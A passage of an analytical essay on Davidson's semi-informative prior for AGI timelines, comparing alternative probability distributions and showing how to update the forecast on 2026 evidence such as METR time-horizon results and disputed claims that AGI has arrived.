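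Matching over 500 years can produce a very sceptical forecast. If the first-trial probability is 1/1000 and AGI needs a hundred achievements, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 1.5% to 0.1%. But the same assumptions imply a less than 0.5% chance of AGI within the first century of effort. Davidson thinks such confidence is unreasonable, given the record of other ambitious projects, though he gives the view some weight by raising his initial probability that AGI is impossible.

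He also simulated a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the achievements in order and can finish at most one per trial. This lowers the early chances for longer and raises the later ones by more. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI overtakes the standard model's after about 50 years. According to a note in Open Philanthropy's copy of the report, the sequential model's chance for the next trial is higher from then on, but within a factor of two of the standard model's. The result again depends on assuming that both models give AGI the same chance in the first century and that the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain.

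### When several achievements are known to remain

The forecast changes much more if the forecaster knows that several independent achievements are still missing. Davidson illustrates this with Laplace's rule, which gives very optimistic forecasts for each achievement taken separately.

| Achievements still missing in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
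| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Each missing achievement has eluded researchers for the same 64 years and has a one in five chance of being reached by 2036, so each additional one divides the 2036 forecast by about five. The chance by 2120 falls more slowly because even hard problems may be solved in a century.

The low figures depend heavily on independence. If AGI originally needed a thousand achievements and researchers had completed 997, the model would still give 0.8% for the last three. It does not count the 997 successes as evidence that the rest are manageable, though most people would. The model also assumes that researchers have been working on every missing achievement since 1956. Davidson suggests that a more plausible way to get a low forecast is to assume that several achievements remain but that researchers have attempted them for only about five years. Under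 Laplace's rule, this instead raises the forecast, because with only five failures each achievement has a 73% chance by 2036, and three together have 38%. A recent start gives a low forecast only if the first-trial probability is also low.

A 2023 essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, similarly gets its low figure by multiplying the chances of a series of steps. It gives an "optimistic" 60% chance to the first step, that researchers will develop the necessary algorithms in time. For the total to be below 1%, the remaining steps must have a combined chance of less than 1 in 60.

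One commenter objected that the steps overlap. The 60% seemed to be the chance that the whole project was feasible, since the argument for it drew on the many ways complicated projects go wrong. Yet later steps lowered the total again in case the algorithms didn't work in a realistic amount of time. If the 60% already allowed for such failures, the essay counts them twice.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Success at one step often means that money, talent and luck have been favourable, which makes the next step more likely. Ten steps at 60% each give a total of 0.6%, but if the first step has a 60% chance and each of the other nine has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the total is 23%.

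Neither calculation can serve as an outside-view prior, because both require a judgement about what AI still lacks. A forecaster with good evidence on that question should use it, but the very low forecast then comes from that evidence and not from the general idea that AGI has many parts.

### Distributions with an end-point

The alternatives so far have concerned the early years. Some forecasters instead believe that AGI will very probably exist by the time total effort reaches a certain amount. Davidson calls this amount an end-point and warns that his framework handles it badly.

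His example has AGI impossible below 10^20 FLOP and 90% likely by 10^40 FLOP, with each order of magnitude as a trial. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, 20/(*N* + 19) must equal 90%, so *N* is about 3.2. The model then puts 31% of the probability in the first order of magnitude and 57% in the first three. Raising the end-point probability from 90% to 95% makes this worse. It puts 49% in the first order of magnitude, so greater confidence that AGI will arrive before a distant limit sharply raises the probability that it will arrive almost immediately.

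Because the distribution has a long tail, it always leaves a good deal of probability for very late arrival, so it can reach 90% by the end-point only if most of the probability falls near the start. Adding virtual successes reduces this concentration, but even with infinitely many, 11% falls in the first order of magnitude, compared with 4.5% under an even spread.

For this situation Davidson uses a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability. He spreads 80% over the twenty orders of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, or 4% each, and leaves 20% for larger amounts. This gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 with cautious spending and 29% with aggressive spending. (Another of his tables has 28%, which matches the stated inputs.)

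Under this distribution, the chance of AGI in the next tenfold increase in computation rises with each increase that passes without it, whereas in the standard model the conditional chance falls. Each tenfold increase has the same 4% of the total probability, which becomes a larger share as the remaining probability shrinks. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest known training run, 77% of the probability remains, so the next tenfold increase has a 4/77, or 5.2%, chance of producing AGI. The evolutionary anchor covers the same range of computation using the standard model.

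| Computation used without producing AGI | Next tenfold increase, log-uniform | Next tenfold increase, evolutionary anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| 10^31 FLOP | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| 10^40 FLOP | 17% | 2.5% |

The two distributions start close together but respond to failure in opposite ways. Under the evolutionary anchor, failure suggests that AGI is harder than it looked. Under the log-uniform distribution, it mainly means that the limit is nearer, so the chance of success rises. That rise is only as believable as the claim that 10^41 FLOP would very probably be enough for AGI. This claim rests on the computation used by evolution, which is hardly an outside-view consideration.

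The shape of the distribution has a large effect on the dates. The next table is based on failures through the end of 2026 and the slowing growth path from the section on computation, in which growth after 2030 comes only from falling prices.

| Distribution over computation | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 2031 | 2054 | 2093 |
| Evolutionary anchor | 2038 | 2084 | 2221 |

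An end-point also justifies distributions that would otherwise be unreasonable, such as the normal distribution. Under a normal distribution, the longer AGI takes, the more confident a forecaster becomes that it will arrive in the next few years, an observation Davidson credits to Fallenstein and Mennen. For example, suppose the distribution is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 20 years. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2050, the forecaster would give it a 38% chance of arriving within ten years. That chance would rise to 73% if AGI still hadn't arrived by 2090, and to 83% if it hadn't by 2110. This growing confidence makes sense if AGI must arrive by a certain date, but not if it might be far harder to develop than anyone supposed.

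### Forecasts from elapsed time alone

At the opposite extreme are forecasts that use nothing but how long something has already lasted. The Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen proposed in 2013 is one of these. If an effort has gone on for *T* years, the chance that it continues for at least *t* more is

(*T*/(*T* + *t*))^α

where α sets how quickly the chance falls. (For the chance of success before the elapsed time doubles, Davidson's report prints 1 − α/2. The correct expression is 1 − (1/2)^α, and the two agree at α = 1.)

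This is the continuous formula from earlier, with α as the number of virtual successes but without *vN*, the term for how hard the task looked beforehand. Davidson found by simulation that any semi-informative prior approximates a Pareto distribution once the years of failure greatly exceed *vN*. At 1/300 with one virtual success, *vN* is 300 years, so AI research is still far from meeting that condition.

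According to *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, Fallenstein and Mennen were forecasting when people would gain a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needed, not when AGI itself would arrive. They compare this point to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway rather than taking off, with AGI coming some time later. Davidson recommends the same approach for events with obvious precursors, such as a large settlement on Mars. The absence of any precursor already rules out such a settlement in the near future, but a prior could still be used to estimate when the first unmistakable signs might appear.

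A Pareto distribution calls for more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median, a point MIRI quotes from the paper. With 70 years elapsed and α = 1, the Pareto median is 2096, the chance within ten years is 12.5%, and the cumulative chance reaches 10% in 2034. A normal distribution centred on 2096 with a standard deviation of 25 years gives about 0.6% within ten years and reaches 10% in 2064. Two forecasters with the same median could therefore differ by 30 years on when the risk becomes serious.

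The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula, with α = 1, by assuming that an observer is equally likely to encounter a process at any point in its lifetime. The observer has a 50% chance of arriving in the first half, in which case the process will last at least as long again. The observer also has a 95% chance of arriving in the middle 95%, in which case the remaining time is between 1/39 and 39 times the time elapsed. For 70 years of AI research, that interval runs from under two years to 2,730 years.

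Davidson uses the example of a new building that has stood for a month to show what such reasoning leaves out. If buildings typically last about 50 years, the standard formula with *vN* set to 50 years gives this one an even chance of standing for another 50, and the month hardly affects the result. In Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, Issa Rice disagrees with Davidson's use of the example. Rice accepts that anyone estimating a building's life should use what they know about other buildings. But he argues that for someone who had never seen a building, the naive answer would be wrong but still reasonable, because every other method would also go wrong with so little data.

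Rice is right that the example doesn't refute the rule for someone who knows nothing else. The disagreement doesn't matter for AGI, though, because forecasters do know something else. Although no AGI project has succeeded, they have seen other ambitious research projects, and even rough knowledge of those rules out the high chance of early success that the Pareto distribution shares with Laplace's rule.

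Gott's argument also assumes that someone is equally likely to ask the question at any moment. A refinement treats each person who asks, rather than each moment, as equally likely. Far more people wonder about AI timelines now than in 1960, and if their number keeps growing until AGI arrives, most of them will ask shortly before it does. With steady exponential growth, a randomly chosen asker has a 50% chance of asking within one doubling time of AGI's arrival. At 11% annual growth, the number of askers doubles every 6.6 years, which would put the median for AGI in 2033.

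This large change from 2096 comes entirely from the assumption about growth. The same argument made in 1980, with the same growth rate, would have put the median in 1986. It always puts the median one doubling away, however many earlier forecasts made this way have been wrong. The version of the model that Davidson rejected, which treats each researcher-year as a trial, has the same fault.

### Which differences matter

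To make the alternatives easier to compare, every distribution in the table below gives AGI a 25% chance within the first century of effort, as the standard model does with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The dates are calculated given that no attempt succeeds by the end of 2026.

| Distribution | AGI by 2036 | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one virtual success | 2.6% | 2067 | 2149 | 2395 |
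| Log-normal with the same initial median | 2.8% | 2065 | 2146 | 2395 |
| Constant conditional chance | 2.8% | 2063 | 2126 | 2267 |
| Flat | 3.0% | 2059 | 2109 | 2191 |
| Two achievements, number remaining unknown | 3.4% | 2057 | 2115 | 2281 |
| A hundred achievements, number remaining unknown | 4.5% | 2049 | 2090 | 2203 |
| Two achievements, both known to remain | 0.3% | 2105 | 2196 | 2436 |

Davidson listed eleven distributions as possible alternatives that he had not investigated and thought his framework could not approximate. One is the log-normal distribution, a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time. When it is set to match the standard model's chance for the first century and its median as seen from 1956, all three dates fall within three years of the standard model's. At least two others on the list already belong to his framework. The Lomax distribution is its continuous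 form, and the Yule–Simon distribution is the case with exactly one virtual failure.

Apart from the last row, the 10% dates span 18 years. Changing the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/1000 moved the 10% date by a century, so Davidson is right that the inputs matter more than the shape for near dates. The medians vary more, ranging over two centuries. Agreement about the century ending in 2056 limits how much the distributions can differ on dates near 2056, but has little effect on much later dates. The opposite happened with the Pareto and normal distributions, which agreed on a median in 2096 but disagreed about the next ten years. A forecaster who cares about the next few decades should therefore set the inputs by asking how likely AGI was over a period ending in those decades, and treat any median centuries away as a by-product of the formula.

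The 10% date is 2105 in the last row, compared with 2057 in the row above it that also has two achievements. Both rows use the same distribution for each achievement, but the last row also takes into account that neither is complete. The end-point in the log-uniform distribution also adds information, about how much computation would be enough, and brings the median forward by more than a century. Changes of this size need evidence about what AI systems can already do or what AGI requires, which the prior excludes by design.

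## Updating the prior on evidence about AI systems

Davidson's prior leaves out everything AI researchers have achieved, so it isn't meant to be a final forecast. To make one, a forecaster first rules out the years that have already passed without AGI. She then raises the probability of an early arrival if the evidence about AI systems fits that better than a late arrival, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

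### Removing the years that have passed

Suppose a model gives AGI a chance *a* of arriving by the end of 2025 and a chance *b* of arriving by the end of 2036. Once 2025 has ended without AGI, the chance by 2036 is

(*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

This correction lowered Davidson's central figure from 8.0% to 4.6%. The formula gives that result only if *a*, the probability assigned to the first five of the sixteen years, is about 3.6%, or about 45% of the total. The rules that count years or research put only about a third of their probability in those five years, so the higher share must come from the rules that count computation.

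Anyone who quotes the report today has to make the same correction. For example, Epoch AI's explainer lists a 6% chance before 2030, but more than half of that was for years that have now passed, leaving about 2.5%. With failures counted to the end of 2026 and growth in computation slowing, the central forecast for 2036 is 4.3%, as worked out earlier. An update made now should start from that figure instead of 8%.

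### Whether AGI has already arrived

The 4.3% assumes that nobody has built AGI yet, which some prominent people now dispute. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model qualified as AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and that Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra met their own definition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived.

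Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that specialists in Australia disputed the claim. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "AGI", which has shifted since the term spread beyond technical papers, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The AGI Society, a scholarly association, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. In the Society's comparison, Astra performed unevenly, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench.

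Davidson's definition is easier to apply because it sets a standard of performance and a limit on cost. In 2021 he listed four things AI systems were nowhere near doing as well as people: being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. Parenting is partly physical, but the other three are reasonable tests of whether AI meets the definition.

Research has changed the most. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reported that the proof had passed a series of independent technical checks, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a proof, had not yet recognised it. But research also involves deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom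 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The other two examples are less favourable to the claim. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas, settled on a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects are being funded, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Producing them is an impressive start, but it isn't the same as running a company. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI under a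 definition that leaves out most actual jobs. As for novels, the blogger Zvi writes in *AI #196* that AI systems are still remarkably bad at writing.

So AI systems did not meet Davidson's definition in late November 2026. They fall short more clearly on breadth than on cost, which is dropping quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on one test of difficult work at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what a different OpenAI model achieved in mathematics, which is a fair objection to Brockman's claim. Davidson's definition does allow a collection of programs, but no known collection covers the tasks that need judgement.

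A forecaster who is not quite sure that existing systems fall short of AGI should include that doubt in her forecast. If she gives a 5% chance that they already qualify, her chance of AGI by 2036 is 5% plus 95% of 4.3%, or 9.1%, which is more than double the 4.3% she would give if she were sure they don't.

If Brockman were right, the prior would not have failed badly. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, it gave a 19% chance of success within 70 years of 1956. An arrival in 2026 would favour the more optimistic inputs, since it was about four times as likely with a first-trial probability of 1/100 as with one of 1/1000.

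### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To update, the forecaster multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if AGI arrives by 2036 ÷ chance of seeing it if AGI does not

For example, a probability of 4.3% corresponds to odds of 0.045. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 0.45, which is a probability of 31%.

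The next table applies several ratios to Davidson's low, central and high figures from 2020 and to the central figure for the end of 2026.

| Likelihood ratio | From 1% | From 4.3% | From 8% | From 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 12% | 21% | 40% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 31% | 47% | 69% |
| 30 | 23% | 57% | 72% | 87% |
| 100 | 50% | 82% | 90% | 96% |

Two people who agree on a likelihood ratio of 10 for the evidence can still end up at 9% and 69% if they start from Davidson's low and high figures. The odds for those figures differ by a factor of 22, and updating both on the same evidence leaves that factor unchanged. At a ratio of 10, starting from the outdated 8% instead of 4.3% raises the updated probability by 16 percentage points.

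Forecasters can easily overlook that the likelihood ratio has an upper limit. Its numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the denominator. A forecaster who thinks there was a 10% chance of seeing the present evidence if AGI doesn't arrive by 2036 can't use a ratio above 10, however well the evidence fits an early arrival. To use a ratio of 100, she would have to put that chance at 1% or less.

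### What the evidence of 2026 is worth

The best-known measurement of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long they took. The horizon is the length of task that the model completes with a chosen probability, usually 50% or 80%. On METR's original chart, it doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

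METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks with clear goals, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain. If AI is speeding up AI research, extrapolating past progress could give AGI dates that are too late.

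This study has serious weaknesses as public evidence. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR says it is sure that faster growth in computation didn't cause the speed-up. But two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and outsiders can't check which view is right.

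The main counter-evidence comes from figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI, which Ramez Naam analyzes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or unsolvable requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR used generally skilled programmers to time the tasks, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast.

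A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if task lengths inside the companies also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the benchmark's present level in about eighteen months. Naam's more important claim is that they aren't doubling that fast, since OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. If that continues, the gap will widen.

For forecasting, it helps to consider separately what the evidence implies about this century and about the next ten years. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the prior gives AGI a 2.6% chance by 2036 and a 17% chance by 2100. Most of the remaining probability is on dates centuries away. Someone who expected AGI in about 2400 would be very unlikely to have predicted that machines would be proving famous conjectures in 2026, so these proofs are strong evidence against AGI arriving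 that late.

If the evidence ruled out AGI arriving after 2100 or never, but gave no clue about which decade of this century to expect, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 2.6/16.7, or 16%. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7. Getting above 16% takes evidence that raises the probability of AGI by 2036 relative to later in the century. The last row of the table assumes that the evidence is three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it arrives between 2037 and 2100.

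| What the forecaster has learned | AGI by 2036 | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond failure to 2026 | 2.6% | 2067 | 2149 | 2395 |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 16% | 2033 | 2043 | 2060 |
| The same, with a factor of 3 for the next ten years | 36% | 2029 | 2033 | 2049 |

The first step moves the median by 335 years, though it contains no information about speed. The public evidence supports that step much better than the next one. METR's doubling times and the speed-up at Anthropic favour a date in the next ten years, while the figures from inside OpenAI and Google favour a later one.

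Even the first step is uncertain, because computers might master work that they can check long before they can choose a good research question. Nearly all the striking results, including the Riemann proof, are in checkable work, and companies can train models on it by rewarding correct answers. Judgement is harder to train because success is difficult to define or slow to appear. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that this gap delays AGI beyond 2100 should lower the 16% to 13% and the 36% to 29%.

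### Evidence that is already in the prior

A likelihood ratio should cover only evidence that the forecaster hasn't already used. The computation rules, for example, already include growth in the largest training run, so bigger training runs are not further evidence for AGI. Similarly, a forecaster who switches from the slowing path to growth by a factor of 5 every year because today's models are impressive has already counted that evidence. On the evolutionary anchor, the switch has the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 2.6.

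Today's evidence can also affect the choice of first-trial probability. That probability is supposed to describe how hard AGI looked in 1956, but anyone choosing it now has seen what language models can do. If this leads her to pick 1/100 instead of 1/300, she has in effect applied a ratio of 2.2 before updating. If she then updates by a ratio of 10, the combined ratio is 22.

A forecaster could treat faster research as an input to the model or as evidence about when AGI will arrive. With 11% growth in research and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 would rise from 5.0% to 7.2% if AI permanently doubled every AI researcher's output from 2027. If effective research effort instead doubled every year until 2036, the chance would be about 21%. A forecaster who adjusts the research count for this speed-up shouldn't also treat METR's findings about Anthropic as separate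 evidence that AGI will arrive soon.

The opposite mistake is to count the weaknesses of current systems twice. Someone may rule out AGI before 2029 because these systems have poor judgement. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and each calendar year counted as a trial, this lowers the forecast for 2036 from 2.6% to 2.1%. The same poor judgement can't then also justify a low likelihood ratio.

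Pieces of evidence can also overlap. METR's horizons, Anthropic's index and most benchmark scores all reflect how well similar models do on checkable tasks, so once the forecaster knows the first result, the others are much less surprising. If each has a likelihood ratio of 4 by itself, multiplying them as if they were independent gives 64 and raises the forecast from 4.3% to 74%. If the second and third add a factor of only 1.5 each, the combined ratio is 9 and the forecast is 29%.

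### Forecasts made from current systems

In late November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. That revision implies a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and failures counted to the end of 2026, the prior gives a 0.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and raising that to 65% would take a ratio of about 340. Almost all of the gap between Legg's forecast and the prior must therefore come from what he already believed, or from a less demanding idea of AGI. A base rate for ambitious technologies can have had very little influence on his forecast.

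The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes its forecasts by extrapolation, without using base rates. According to Naam, its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* predicted that AI systems would by now be completing software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. These predictions cover software work on METR's scale, not the ability to do every cognitive task at human cost.

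Zvi also extrapolates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, arguing that a naive reading of METR's Anthropic study puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, less than a year away. He allows that bottlenecks might appear or that the companies might stop. Ajeya Cotra, who made the forecast from training computation and now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Her claim is about the pace of research at one company, so it can't be used directly as a probability of AGI.

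Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate. Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks that AI could handle by a factor of more than 100. Such forecasters have also seen METR's charts, so their forecasts are not independent of that evidence. Similarly, updating on Legg's 65% as well as applying a likelihood ratio for the same autumn's results would count those results twice.

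### How people have used the prior

Davidson's 8% was already close to Holden Karnofsky's figure of more than 10% for transformative AI. Moving from 8% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, so, allowing for the different definitions, someone starting from Davidson's prior in 2021 needed very little evidence from the state of AI research to accept Karnofsky's claim.

In 2021 Davidson also suggested how to adjust the forecast for other evidence. The limits of existing systems were a reason to lower the probability for the next few years. Surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's work on computation both supported higher probabilities than his own. Economic history gave mixed evidence, because growth per person in the United States had been steady for 150 years, while many models of long-run world output predicted an acceleration. Five years later, the limits of AI systems are largely no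 longer a reason to lower the forecast, at least for checkable work.

Epoch AI's explainer lists Davidson's probabilities for AGI under the heading of transformative AI, though the two milestones could be years apart.

Some people in AI safety have complained that funders gave the report far too much weight. They said funders expected AGI to take two or three times as long as the typical safety researcher did, and dismissed the difference as bias because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on safety. They also argued that funders should discard the prior because it had failed to predict machines that could pass the Turing test. They made similar criticisms of Davidson's later modelling, which starts from an estimate of how much computation AGI needs, the question his prior set aside.

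The Turing test argument is evidence against the prior, but weaker evidence than the critics claim. Suppose machines first passed the test in 2023, after 67 years of effort. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the prior gave an 18% chance of success by then. With 1/100, which may suit an easier goal better, it gave 40%. If a rival method had given 90%, the success would favour the rival by a factor of 5 or 2.2, respectively. Someone who had trusted both methods equally should now give the prior a weight of between 17% and 31%, down from 50%.

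The case for keeping a separate prior is that enthusiasm affects much of the other evidence, but not historical facts such as how long physicists took to build the atom bomb. Safety researchers who expect AGI soon are a self-selected group, as the funders suspected, although the wish not to sound like a crank pushes other people towards later dates. The companies also have a financial interest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR reviewed its data, and Anthropic decided which findings METR could publish.

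But a starting point is only useful if it is updated. A funder who in late 2026 still put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 8% would be applying a likelihood ratio of just 1.9 to everything AI researchers have achieved since 1956. A ratio that low is very hard to defend.
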